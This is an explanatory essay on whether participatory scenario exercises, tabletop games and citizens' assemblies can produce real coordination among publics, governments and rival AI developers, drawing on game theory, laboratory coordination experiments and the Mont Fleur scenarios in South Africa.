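# Can participatory scenario exercises create real coordination around AI futures?

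## The exercises, and what would count as coordination

A participatory scenario exercise is an organised process in which affected people or decision makers build, play through or judge scenarios together. Scenarios are consistent stories of how events might unfold, told to guide choices rather than to forecast. Armies, oil companies, town councils and, in recent years, people worried about artificial intelligence have run such exercises under many names. *Our futures* (Ramos, Sweeney and colleagues, 2019), written for the British innovation foundation Nesta, reviewed more than 300 cases that involved citizens. It gave the practice three aims: to spread long-term thinking beyond experts, to help people imagine the futures they want, and to turn those images into new collective action in the present.

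The last aim is by far the hardest to check. Suppose thirty residents, a few civil servants and two engineers from an AI company spend a weekend imagining the year 2035, and agree that no company should release a system it cannot control. Does anyone act differently afterwards because of the weekend? If the engineers persuade their employer to hold back a release, does the employer still hold back once a competitor has released something similar and customers are leaving?

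### Four families of exercise

In a scenario workshop, people with different stakes in a question explore contrasting futures and discuss which they prefer and how to get there. Ramos and colleagues describe one in Hawai'i, where futures researchers turned four hotel rooms into four versions of the islands in 2060. In one room, visitors heard a chief executive report on negotiations to buy an island. In another, they sat on the floor and had to work out how to feed everyone on the largest island. Officials, academics, civil society groups and native Hawaiians went through the rooms and then talked about the future they wanted.

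Some well-known AI scenarios are produced differently. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, built its 2025 set with its own staff and a group of outside experts. They listed 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded the implausible and irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. Policymakers can learn a good deal from the result, but someone who reads a finished scenario alone does not learn what other readers intend to do.

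A tabletop exercise puts people in roles. In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team picks up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator works out the consequences of all the moves at once. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play, or about four and a half hours a game.

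Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies both bring together a cross-section of the public and include experts and small-group discussion, but they differ in what participants produce. Participants in a deliberative poll individually fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the result is the change in their answers. Members of an assembly have to write recommendations together and vote on them, often with a minority report for those who disagree.

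The table's averages for polls and assemblies come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). For that report, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collected 289 processes commissioned by public authorities. The figures for tabletop exercises are those of Intelligence Rising.

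| Exercise | Who takes part | How organisers find them | What they do | Length | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario workshop | Residents, officials, experts and businesses, in varying mixtures | Mostly by inviting groups they think relevant | Explore contrasting futures and discuss which to pursue | No standard length | Scenarios, visions, sometimes plans |
| Tabletop exercise | Usually 8–12 players | Mostly through existing groups that arrange a game | Act for governments and companies over several turns | About 4.5 hours | Players' experience, facilitators' notes |
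| Deliberative poll | 226 people | Random sample | Answer a survey, question experts, discuss, answer again | 1.6 days | Measured changes of opinion |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | Lottery, balanced to match the population | Hear evidence, deliberate, vote | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations |

The assembly figures come from only six cases. Many events now called assemblies, especially in Britain, are what the OECD classes as citizens' juries or panels, which average 34 people and about four days. In *Key trends*, Česnulaitytė reports that the average assembly costs about €1.8 million and the average jury about €67,000.

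Polls and assemblies depend on sortition, the choice of participants by lottery. Organisers usually do this in two stages. They first send invitations to a large random sample of the population, typically 10,000 to 20,000 letters. They then draw again from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, gender, place of residence and some measure of income or education. They do this because, as Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė explain, an open call attracts people who are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. When officials pick the participants, the groups with most to lose from a decision tend to dominate.

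A lottery reduces both problems but does not remove self-selection, because the second draw includes only people who accepted the first invitation. People who have no interest in AI, or no trust in the minister who signed the invitation, will probably throw it away, and balancing for age and income does not correct for their absence. Climate Assembly UK therefore also balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change. The French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographic criteria. One argument for the French choice is that each extra correction gives critics a reason to suspect that the government is arranging the result.

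Scenario workshops rarely choose participants by lottery. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) reviewed 85 papers on futures exercises with members of the public. In 54, the organisers sought out specific groups, such as young people or local residents, and in ten they aimed for a representative sample.

### Where the methods came from

Scenarios began as a tool for planners with adversaries. Analysts gamed nuclear catastrophes in the 1960s, while Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND, an American research institute close to the military. Shell then used scenarios to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors, which made the technique popular in business. In each case, one organisation was preparing for what others might do. People later used scenarios to bring opponents together, as Adam Kahane did at Mont Fleur in South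 Africa. A democratic strand had meanwhile developed within futures studies. Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert complained in 1987 that "the man in the street has practically no say" in shaping the future, and proposed workshops in which the public would imagine desirable futures and plan how to reach them.

Sortition has a separate history. Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, and James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly, on electoral reform, in 2004. A first wave of processes in the late 1990s consisted mostly of German "planning cells" and Danish consensus conferences, and numbers have risen again since about 2011. By 2023 the OECD had counted 716 processes in 28 of its member countries, involving more than 80,000 randomly selected people. *2025 review* (2026) reports 58 processes launched or completed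 in Germany in 2025.

AI became a subject late in both traditions. When Avin surveyed the available methods in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024, but first written some years earlier), he knew of no participatory workshop on the long-term future of AI, and that gap led directly to Intelligence Rising. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found 59 computing papers from the past decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

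### Coordination, and whose

Coordination means that several parties choose compatible actions because each expects the others to do their part. Two AI developers coordinate, for example, if each delays a model because it expects the other to do the same, and would otherwise have gone ahead. If they happen to delay in the same month, one for lack of chips and the other after a failed safety test, they have not coordinated.

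Three groups might coordinate over AI, each in a different way. Members of the public would have to back the same demands, preferably across political camps, and believe that enough others will support them too. Governments would have to adopt rules that fit together, so that a restriction in one country does not simply move the work to another. Rival developers have the least freedom to act, since a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. If they would all do best by slowing down together, but none will risk it without trusting the others to do the same, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt.

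Most exercises leave out the parties that would need to coordinate, or include only one side. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, four were for AI companies and nineteen were for university courses, other training courses or student groups. A student who plays the Chinese government may come to understand its position well, but cannot make commitments on its behalf.

### Four levels of outcome

An exercise can succeed at four levels, and claims about "impact" often confuse them. The most modest is learning, where participants come to understand something new. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, but its three lead facilitators report that they learned from running it too, and now worry considerably more that a race for AI could end in direct military conflict.

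Participants may also change their opinion about what should happen. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI agents draft AI policy, participants say before each process how they would divide funding across a set of priorities, and they answer another survey afterwards. Someone who moved money from one priority to another would have changed an opinion, regardless of what else they learned.

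An agreed text is a further step, but the same experiment shows that an exercise can produce a text without agreement. In one version, participants work directly on the policy with an AI "Policy Writer" and several AI agents. In another, the Policy Writer interviews the participants and AI agents that play the public, governments and companies, then writes the policy with no more human input. The participants haven't agreed to that policy unless they are asked to approve it and do so.

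The most demanding level of coordination is a kept commitment, and one of the factors CFG considered is a good test case. A leading AI company reaches a capability threshold at which its own safety policy requires it to pause, because the necessary protections are not ready. CFG's researchers were very unsure whether the company would pause or find a way to carry on. If it paused, it would have kept a commitment even though doing so put it at a disadvantage.

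Each step can fail for a different reason. People who learn more about an issue may only find better arguments for what they already believed. A group whose average opinion has shifted may still be unable to find one sentence that most members will sign, because averaging private survey answers doesn't require people to agree on a wording. The people who sign are often not the ones who must act. In an urban workshop that Barendregt and colleagues discuss, residents, officials, technology experts and business people had an equal part in producing ideas, but only the local council could take the ideas forward. Barendregt and colleagues judged that 44 of the 85 exercises gave citizens a voice but no real power over the process and its outcome, 16 gave them that power, and 25 were impossible to classify.

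The levels do not have to come in order. A company may keep a promise because a new law requires it to, even if no one there has learned anything or changed their mind.

### What evidence can show

Surveying participants before and after an exercise is the natural way to measure learning and opinion, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of the exercise from that of other events. If an AI system causes a serious accident between the two surveys, people who stayed at home will change their answers too. The study therefore needs a control group of similar people who answer both surveys but do not attend. Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 57% among controls. The exercise then accounts for about five points of the 12-point rise. This estimate is sound only if the controls really are similar to the participants. People who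 turned down the invitation make a poor comparison, since whatever kept them away may also affect how their views change.

Few researchers check later whether an exercise's effects last, which is one reason Ramos and colleagues call the evidence base for participatory futures "sketchy". One exception is Future Design, in which residents of Japanese towns play the part of people living there 45 years from now. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who invented the method, reports that a survey six months after one session found that it had changed how individuals think. That finding doesn't show whether the residents voted, spent or built differently.

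A general difficulty with the field's evidence is that much of it comes from organisers and participants. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that the most common form of evaluation in the OECD's collection was an anonymous survey of participants (67%), while academics analysed 17% of the processes and independent evaluators 7%. Participants can judge whether the discussion was fair, but they are poorly placed to report what a ministry did a year later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators designed the game, ran it, narrated its events and then wrote the paper. They took some care, having an outside colleague lead the sessions in which they compared notes, but they had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

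Selection adds to the problem, because participants are seldom typical. Groups found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. If such players leave a game convinced that AI races are dangerous, many of them may have believed it beforehand. The cases with known outcomes are selected too. The OECD found data on whether authorities carried out recommendations for just 55 processes, about a fifth of its collection, and an authority that has acted on its citizens' advice has more reason to keep records than one that has ignored it.

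Surveys are not much use for assessing agreed texts and commitments, so researchers have to trace a decision back to its causes. Ramos and colleagues credit the Hawai'i workshop with a climate law, Act 286, passed in 2012. But the State Office of Planning had requested the workshop as part of its existing work on climate change, so the same concern could have produced both the workshop and the law. Settling this would require drafts of the bill from before and after the workshop, and interviews with the legislators about where its wording came from. The same doubt applies to CIMULACT, a European exercise that consulted citizens in 30 countries on research priorities. Nearly two thirds of its topics appeared in the European Union's research programme for 2018–2020, and a formal evaluation concluded that it had influenced the programme. The extent of that influence depends on how many of those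 topics officials would have included anyway, which can't be determined from the overlap alone.

An exercise's effect is easier to trace when the authority has said in advance what it will do with the result. In 2017 the South Korean government gave 471 citizens a mandate to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming, and the government did. The OECD recommends that authorities commit publicly to a response and report regularly on how they carry it out. This is courteous to participants who have given up their time, and it gives researchers a record to follow.

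Establishing coordination among rival AI developers takes more evidence. A company that promised to pause at a certain level of danger, and has not reached that level, has kept its promise, but the promise has not been tested. The test comes when the company would lose money or its lead by pausing. Evidence of coordination would then have to include what the company did, what it expected its competitors to do, and whether an exercise they had all joined influenced that expectation.

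## How a shared picture of the future could change what rivals do

An AI company deciding whether to pause must judge how good each outcome would be for it and what its rivals will do. A scenario exercise might change either judgment, but whether the company then acts differently depends on its incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two simple models of those incentives. A shared vision can change the company's decision in one model, but should make no difference by itself in the other.

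### Two games that look alike

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can get a shorter sentence by informing on the other. Informing is the better choice whatever the other suspect does, so both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay is right to go after the hare.

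Suppose six AI companies must each choose between pausing and racing. The numbers below are illustrative and represent how much one company values each outcome.

| One company's choice | All five rivals pause | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if the game is a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, if the game is a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing if its rivals pause, and 3 by racing and 0 by pausing if they race. All six companies could attend the same workshop, understand the situation correctly, sincerely agree that a joint pause would be better for everyone than a race, and still race afterward. To get a different result, someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on any company that races would be enough, because racing would then bring 3 when the others pause, less than the 4 from pausing.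 Companies that meet repeatedly can sometimes punish each other in a similar way, by answering one company's race with their own.

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang have argued that the AI race is a stag hunt. This game has two stable outcomes, one where every company pauses and one where every company races, because no company gains by switching alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other, and a scenario exercise could influence those expectations. However, a company that expects to win outright and keep the prize would probably rank the outcomes differently than a stag hunt assumes.

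### How much trust a pause needs

In the stag hunt, if *p* is the chance that all five rivals pause, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, because the company gets 4 if they all pause and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3. The company should pause only if 4*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.75.

The more rivals the company has, the more confident it must be in each one before it pauses. If it thinks each of its five rivals has a 0.9 chance of pausing, independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Pausing is then worth only about 2.4, so the company races. It would have to put each rival's chance of pausing at about 0.944 before pausing became worthwhile. With two rivals, 0.9 would be enough, because 0.9² is 0.81. So six companies that all want the pause, and all think each of the others will probably pause, can still end up racing.

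An exercise could also change things other than trust. If a scenario about the dangers convinces the company that racing is worth 2 instead of 3, it needs only a 0.5 chance that all five rivals will pause, so 0.59 is enough. The required chance also falls to 0.5 if racing is still worth 3 but a company that pauses alone would get 2, perhaps because a government has promised to buy its products. It also matters whether the rivals act independently. Suppose one inspection scheme covers all five, and there is a 0.9 chance that it works and they all pause. Then *p* is 0.9, although the company trusts each rival no more than before.

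### Focal points and common knowledge

Companies that want to coordinate also have to choose the same action. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option people choose because it stands out and they expect it to stand out to the others too. A named test with a pass mark might give companies a focal point, but "pause when the systems become dangerous" doesn't, since each company can read it differently.

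A company's choice also depends on what it thinks its rivals believe. Suppose a consultant briefs two chief executives separately and convinces both that a race would be a disaster. Neither knows that the other has changed their mind, so each still expects the other to race and may race as a result. If they hear the briefing together and each says aloud that it was convincing, each knows that the other is convinced, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This is common knowledge, which the philosopher David Lewis put at the centre of his account of social conventions in *Convention* (1969). Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), used it to explain public ceremonies, where people see the ceremony and also see everybody else seeing it.

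This is a good argument for holding a workshop instead of sending everyone the same report. But only the people in the room share the common knowledge. An executive's board and investors weren't there, and rival executives know that.

The participants also need to mean the same thing by their words. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, formally added common knowledge of language to the theory of how talk helps players coordinate. If one company takes "pause" to mean that it will train no larger models, and another takes it to mean that it will release none, each can keep its word and still seem to the other to be cheating.

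### When everyone has a reason to promise

In the stag hunt above, the payoff from racing is 3 whatever the rivals do, so a company that means to race has no reason to trick the others into pausing by lying about its plans. But a real company that raced would probably benefit if its rivals paused, since it would have less competition for customers and engineers. Suppose racing yields 3.5 if all the others pause and 3 if they don't. The game is still a stag hunt, because a joint pause yields 4. But the company should now pause only if 4*p* > 3.5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to exceed about 0.857. To reach that, it has to put the chance that each of the five rivals will pause at about 0.97.

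The change also weakens promises. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in such a game an agreement to cooperate conveys no information about what the players will do. A company wants its rivals to pause whether it plans to pause or race, so it will promise to pause in either case, and its rivals can't infer its plans from the promise. Public safety pledges by AI companies are open to the same doubt, since they are mostly cheap talk, meaning statements that companies can make and break without penalty.

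Joseph Farrell, another economist, thought it was enough for a promise to be self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects others to believe it does best by keeping it. The company's promise meets this standard, because if the rivals believe it and pause, the company gets 4 by pausing and 3.5 by racing. But it fails Aumann's test, which also requires a promise to be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true.

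Farrell also thought timing mattered. He found Aumann's argument compelling if a company has already decided what to do when it speaks. But a company that speaks before deciding may reason that the others will probably believe it, and that it would therefore do better to pause. Schlag and Vida (2015) modelled both cases, assuming that players believe messages whenever they can. In Aumann's game, talk led to the better outcome when it was about future plans, but was useless when it was about moves already made.

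### What talk does in the laboratory

Economists have tested this with pairs of students playing for money. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues used a stag hunt without Aumann's complication. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, pairs never reached the better outcome. They reached it in 53% of rounds when one player could send a message and in 90% when both could.

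Clark, Kay and Sefton reran that game in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), then changed the payoffs so that a player who chose safely earned 900 if the other took the risk and only 700 otherwise. When both players had announced the risky choice, they made it 96% of the time in the original version and 50% in the new one. This is strong evidence for Aumann, because the payoffs changed and the form of communication did not. The messages still had some effect, since players made the risky choice 42% of the time with them and 19% without.

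The results of a third experiment were much more favorable to communication. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, played three versions of Aumann's game in pairs, changing partners every round. One player in each pair stated an intention by ticking a box on a slip of paper, and then both players chose their moves.

| Game and order of events | Senders who promised to cooperate | All choices that were cooperative |
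|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 35% |
| Stag hunt, promise before choice | 95% | 91% |
| Stag hunt, choice before promise | 82% | 47% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choice | 79% | 10% |

Players cooperated about as often in the riskiest version, where they needed to be seven-eighths sure of their partner, as in the safest, where two-thirds was enough. When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen, results varied widely between groups: in one group of six, a promise to cooperate almost never led to cooperation, and in another it always did. Overall, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. So Farrell was right about timing, at least for these students. The contrast with Clark and colleagues is harder to explain. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one person's, that a written slip may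 carry more weight than a message on a screen, and that the students in the two studies may have expected different things of each other.

Talking can increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, despite what the last row of the table might suggest. In a 1995 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, David Sally found that discussion raised cooperation in such dilemmas by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet again found a large average effect in 2010, and the effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion than for written messages. People who have talked in person evidently feel some obligation to do as they said. That is encouraging for workshops, but the subjects in these experiments usually decide only for themselves and for small sums. An executive who makes a promise in person may feel bound by it, but the decision to keep it may rest with colleagues who never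 met the people it was made to.

### One defector is enough

In a two-player game, each player has only one other person to worry about. The closest laboratory equivalent to a pause among many companies is the minimum-effort game, in which everyone's earnings depend on whoever does least. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known version in 1990. In each round, players picked an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned $1.30 if all picked 7 and $0.70 if all picked 1, but a player who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned $0.10.

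Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, that groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the worst outcome. Several other research teams have had the same result with as few as six players. Pairs reached the best outcome when they stayed together, but not when players changed partners. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, traced the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others would do. All the players already preferred the outcome at 7.

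Letting players send messages before they choose solves part of this problem. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play the same game for eight rounds. In some sessions, every player first announced a number, and everyone saw how many players had announced each number. By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight sessions with messages and in none of the four without.

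Starting with high choices made little difference. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round with or without messages, but in three of the four sessions without messages, one person chose 1 and the rest soon followed. Messages seem to have helped mainly by letting groups recover. They could also make things worse. In one of the two failed sessions with messages, choices fell to the lowest level and average earnings were lower than in any session without messages. Players in the failed sessions often announced 7 and then chose a lower number, which reduced the earnings of anyone who believed them.

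Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups coordinate better when the best outcome pays much more than the safe one, when a failed attempt loses them little, and when they have more rounds and can raise their effort in small steps. AI developers in a race probably lack some of these advantages, since a company that pauses for a year while its rivals carry on may not get a second attempt.

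### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in all these games knew exactly what each outcome would pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students in groups of ten and gave each student money to buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip paid every member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15. Before buying, members proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

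When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten avoided the catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In both conditions at least half the students bought exactly 15 chips, the obvious focal point for ten people who need 150. For another 20 groups, the experimenters let chance pick a threshold between 100 and 200. Sixteen of these groups bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four left its probability at 80% or more. On average, the 20 groups had proposed a target of about 167 chips, higher than the other groups had, but bought fewer than 80.

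Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty about the threshold turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of 150, if the other nine members buy 135 chips, the tenth member's last five chips cost €5 and prevent a loss of €15. With the threshold spread evenly over 100 values, an additional €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer and cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. That leaves the buyer €0.80 worse off. The group as a whole gets €2 of benefit from the chip, so everyone wants the others to buy.

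The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth buying only if the possible thresholds span no more than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment in which 500 students played the game under five different ranges.

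| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, which would make this an extension of the earlier experiment, not an independent confirmation. Others have since found the effect, though it was not always as strong. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90% of groups gave at least that much, but only 30% did when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. A warning halfway through that narrowed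 the range to $108–$132 raised the figure to 70%, although with ten groups in each condition this could be chance. A vaguer warning hardly helped.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a newer experiment by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people, found that the difficulty of the target matters too. When safety required three quarters of the group's money, 64% of groups reached a known threshold and 28% reached the midpoint of an uncertain range. When it required half, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions, and 80% of groups still gave enough to reach the midpoint. Uncertainty about where danger begins therefore harms cooperation most when people have to give up a lot, as a company would in a long pause.

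The experiments suggest that people at an exercise could still cooperate if they disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they all think it bad enough to be worth avoiding. Disagreement about which level of capability would cause the catastrophe is much more damaging to cooperation. If the threshold might be the next model or five models later, each company can tell itself that one more step will probably be safe.

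AI companies are in a worse position than Barrett and Dannenberg's students, who at least agreed on the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the probabilities either, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes the findings on this as mixed. People who work on AI often disagree about the odds, and some doubt that there is any threshold. For a company run by such sceptics, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at best, and companies that take the danger seriously have to allow for that. If each of five rivals has a one-in-ten chance of being a sceptic, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is, and that alone is enough to make the pause in the example fail.

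Participants in an exercise could try to get round this by agreeing on an artificial line, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities. That would give them a focal point, but everyone would know that going slightly over the line would not by itself cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg think this is what went wrong with the 2°C target for global warming. They recommend attaching a consequence that people control. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, so each country wants to join if the others do.

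### What an exercise would have to do

A shared picture of the future can change rivals' behaviour only if every company that could spoil a pause prefers a joint pause to racing alone. Organisers could test this by asking each company, in confidence, what it would do if it were certain that all the others would pause. If one would race anyway, better mutual understanding won't help, and participants would do better to spend their time on inspections and penalties.

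The people who attend must also be able to decide for their companies, or at least persuade those who do, and every important rival must take part. Suppose a company leaves a workshop certain that four rivals will pause, but the fifth did not attend and the company gives it a 0.7 chance of pausing. Then *p* is 0.7, and the company still races.

The companies have to agree on a specific action to take at a threshold they can all recognise, and each has to see the others accept it. Charness's results suggest doing this before the companies have settled their plans, because a promise from someone who has already decided is much less useful.

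One meeting is unlikely to be enough. In the newer experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players' opening pledges did not predict what they gave, but the pledges they made halfway through, after watching each other for five rounds, did. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos found that groups playing a minimum-effort game did better when players gradually committed to what they said as they talked than when their talk was not binding. Companies could copy this by each giving up something small and visible before anyone gives up something large.

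Rivals who practice cooperating may still fail to cooperate when they have something to lose. Van Huyck and his colleagues made high effort free for a while in four of their six sessions, and the groups soon reached the best outcome. When effort cost money again, they fell back to the worst one. Players who lose nothing by pausing in a tabletop exercise may therefore learn little about what the others will do when pausing means a real loss.

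## Building scenarios with opponents

Adam Kahane, who once ran the team that wrote social and political scenarios for Shell, works with people who often blame each other for the trouble they are in. Unlike most players in a tabletop exercise, they have a great deal to lose. In his method, transformative scenario planning, opponents write a few stories together about how their conflict might turn out.

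The leaders of a divided country have some say in its future, whereas Shell couldn't control the price of oil. *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) therefore treats national scenarios as options as well as possibilities, since some of the futures will come about only if people choose them. The companies and governments that build and regulate AI also have some say in how it develops.

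### From a list of uncertainties to a few stories

The organisers first convene a team, which Kahane says in *Transformative Scenario Planning* (2012) should be made up of influential people who together cover every side of the problem. A lottery wouldn't work, because the organisers need members whose own organisations will listen to them afterwards. *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) compared 23 projects about land and natural resources, most of them less polarised than the conflicts Kahane works on. The projects averaged 52 participants each, and a typical project held three one-day workshops over a year.

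The team then lists the forces that could shape the outcome and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. Important but predictable forces, such as population growth, belong in every story, while the important and uncertain ones vary between stories. A common shortcut is to take the two most important uncertain forces, give each two possible outcomes and combine them to make four stories. *Systematic evaluation of scenario assessments supporting sustainable integrated natural resources management* (Reinhardt, Liersch and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team in the Rwenzori region of Uganda did this. The team chose local people's environmental awareness and the government's ability to enforce its laws, and named three of the four resulting stories "ideal", "worst case" and "current Ugandan". A team working on AI might choose how suddenly capabilities improve and whether rival states let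 each other inspect their data centres.

The next step is to write the scenarios. Of the 23 projects that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared, 15 chose four scenarios, often because that was a manageable number for participants to discuss. Each story needs a chain of events that people from every camp find believable, and a short name they can use in later arguments.

To test a story, the team asks whether each event would lead to the next. In southern Tunisia, participants wrote about an economy that opened its markets and grew fast until 2050, then decided that such growth couldn't last. They thought it would expose the country to shocks abroad, widen the gap between rich and poor and use up the water, and that Tunisians wouldn't tolerate the environmental damage. So they added a change of course partway through. Early runs of a computer model supported their concern about water, since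 groundwater ran out quickly in that scenario.

Finally, the team takes its stories to parties, unions, companies and the press, and its members return to their own organisations to act on what they learned. Kahane (2010), in *Learning from Experience*, lists four results to expect: better understanding, stronger relationships, clearer intentions, and new initiatives that grow out of the other three. Only the new initiatives change anything outside the exercise.

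### Why nobody has to promise anything

Kahane thinks the method works partly because it is "informal and noncommittal". If a party's chief economist admits during a negotiation that her party's spending plans could ruin the country, she weakens her side's position, and her colleagues may not forgive her. In a scenario workshop, she can help write a story in which some future government ruins the country by overspending, while claiming only that this could happen. Opponents can often agree about what could happen even when they are far from agreeing about what should happen.

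This freedom has a drawback. Companies in a stag hunt need a reason to believe that their rivals will pause, and a conversation without promises gives them little more than a better guess. The conversation could still help them discover that they all prefer a joint pause, but they would need some other process to assure each other that they will follow through. South Africa already had such a process in 1991, in the formal negotiations to end apartheid.

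### Mont Fleur

South Africans set up dozens of forums on housing, education, the economy and other issues between Nelson Mandela's release from prison in February 1990 and the country's first election open to all races in April 1994. One of them met in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town. *Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2005), an account by Kahane's consultancy, Reos Partners, describes a team of 22 politicians, activists, academics and business people from across the ideological spectrum. They took part as individuals and met for three three-day workshops, although Kahane also mentions a fourth.

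Their four scenarios depend on three successive questions: whether the white government negotiates a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government can afford its policies. In Ostrich, the white government hides from the problem instead of settling, and the conflict goes on. In Lame Duck, there is a settlement, but the transition isn't quick or decisive, and a weak coalition satisfies no one by trying to please everyone. In Icarus, a popular black government comes to power with good intentions but spends far more than the country can sustain and crashes the economy. In Flight of the Flamingos, the new government lives within its means, and conditions improve slowly for everyone.

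The team published a 14-page summary as a newspaper insert in July 1992, made a half-hour video with cartoons, and discussed the stories with more than fifty groups. The stories' names caught on, and Reos Partners report that F. W. de Klerk, the white president, responded with "I am not an Ostrich." The team disbanded at the end of 1992.

According to Kahane, Icarus had the most influence. Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), generally assumed it could pay for rapid improvements by redistributing the wealth of rich whites. Its two leading economists, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, presented the scenarios to the party leadership, including Mandela. Some there objected to Icarus. Joe Slovo, chairman of the Communist Party, answered that they had to take it seriously, and cited the failures of socialist programmes he had seen in the Soviet Union and elsewhere.

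Derek Keys, de Klerk's finance minister, came to one of the workshops and offered one evening to share a briefing he had just given the cabinet, which led to a long conversation. According to the journalist Patti Waldmeir, whom Kahane quotes, Manuel repeated the briefing to Mandela, who was frightened by it and decided that the stalled constitutional talks had to move forward.

Kahane links these events to Growth, Employment and Redistribution (GEAR), the cautious economic policy that the ANC government adopted in 1996. The people he quotes later ran that policy. Manuel became finance minister, and in 2000 he said that the line from Mont Fleur to GEAR was not straight but that "there's a fair amount in all that going back to Mont Fleur". Mboweni became governor of the central bank, and at his inauguration in 1999 he assured bankers that "We are not Icarus".

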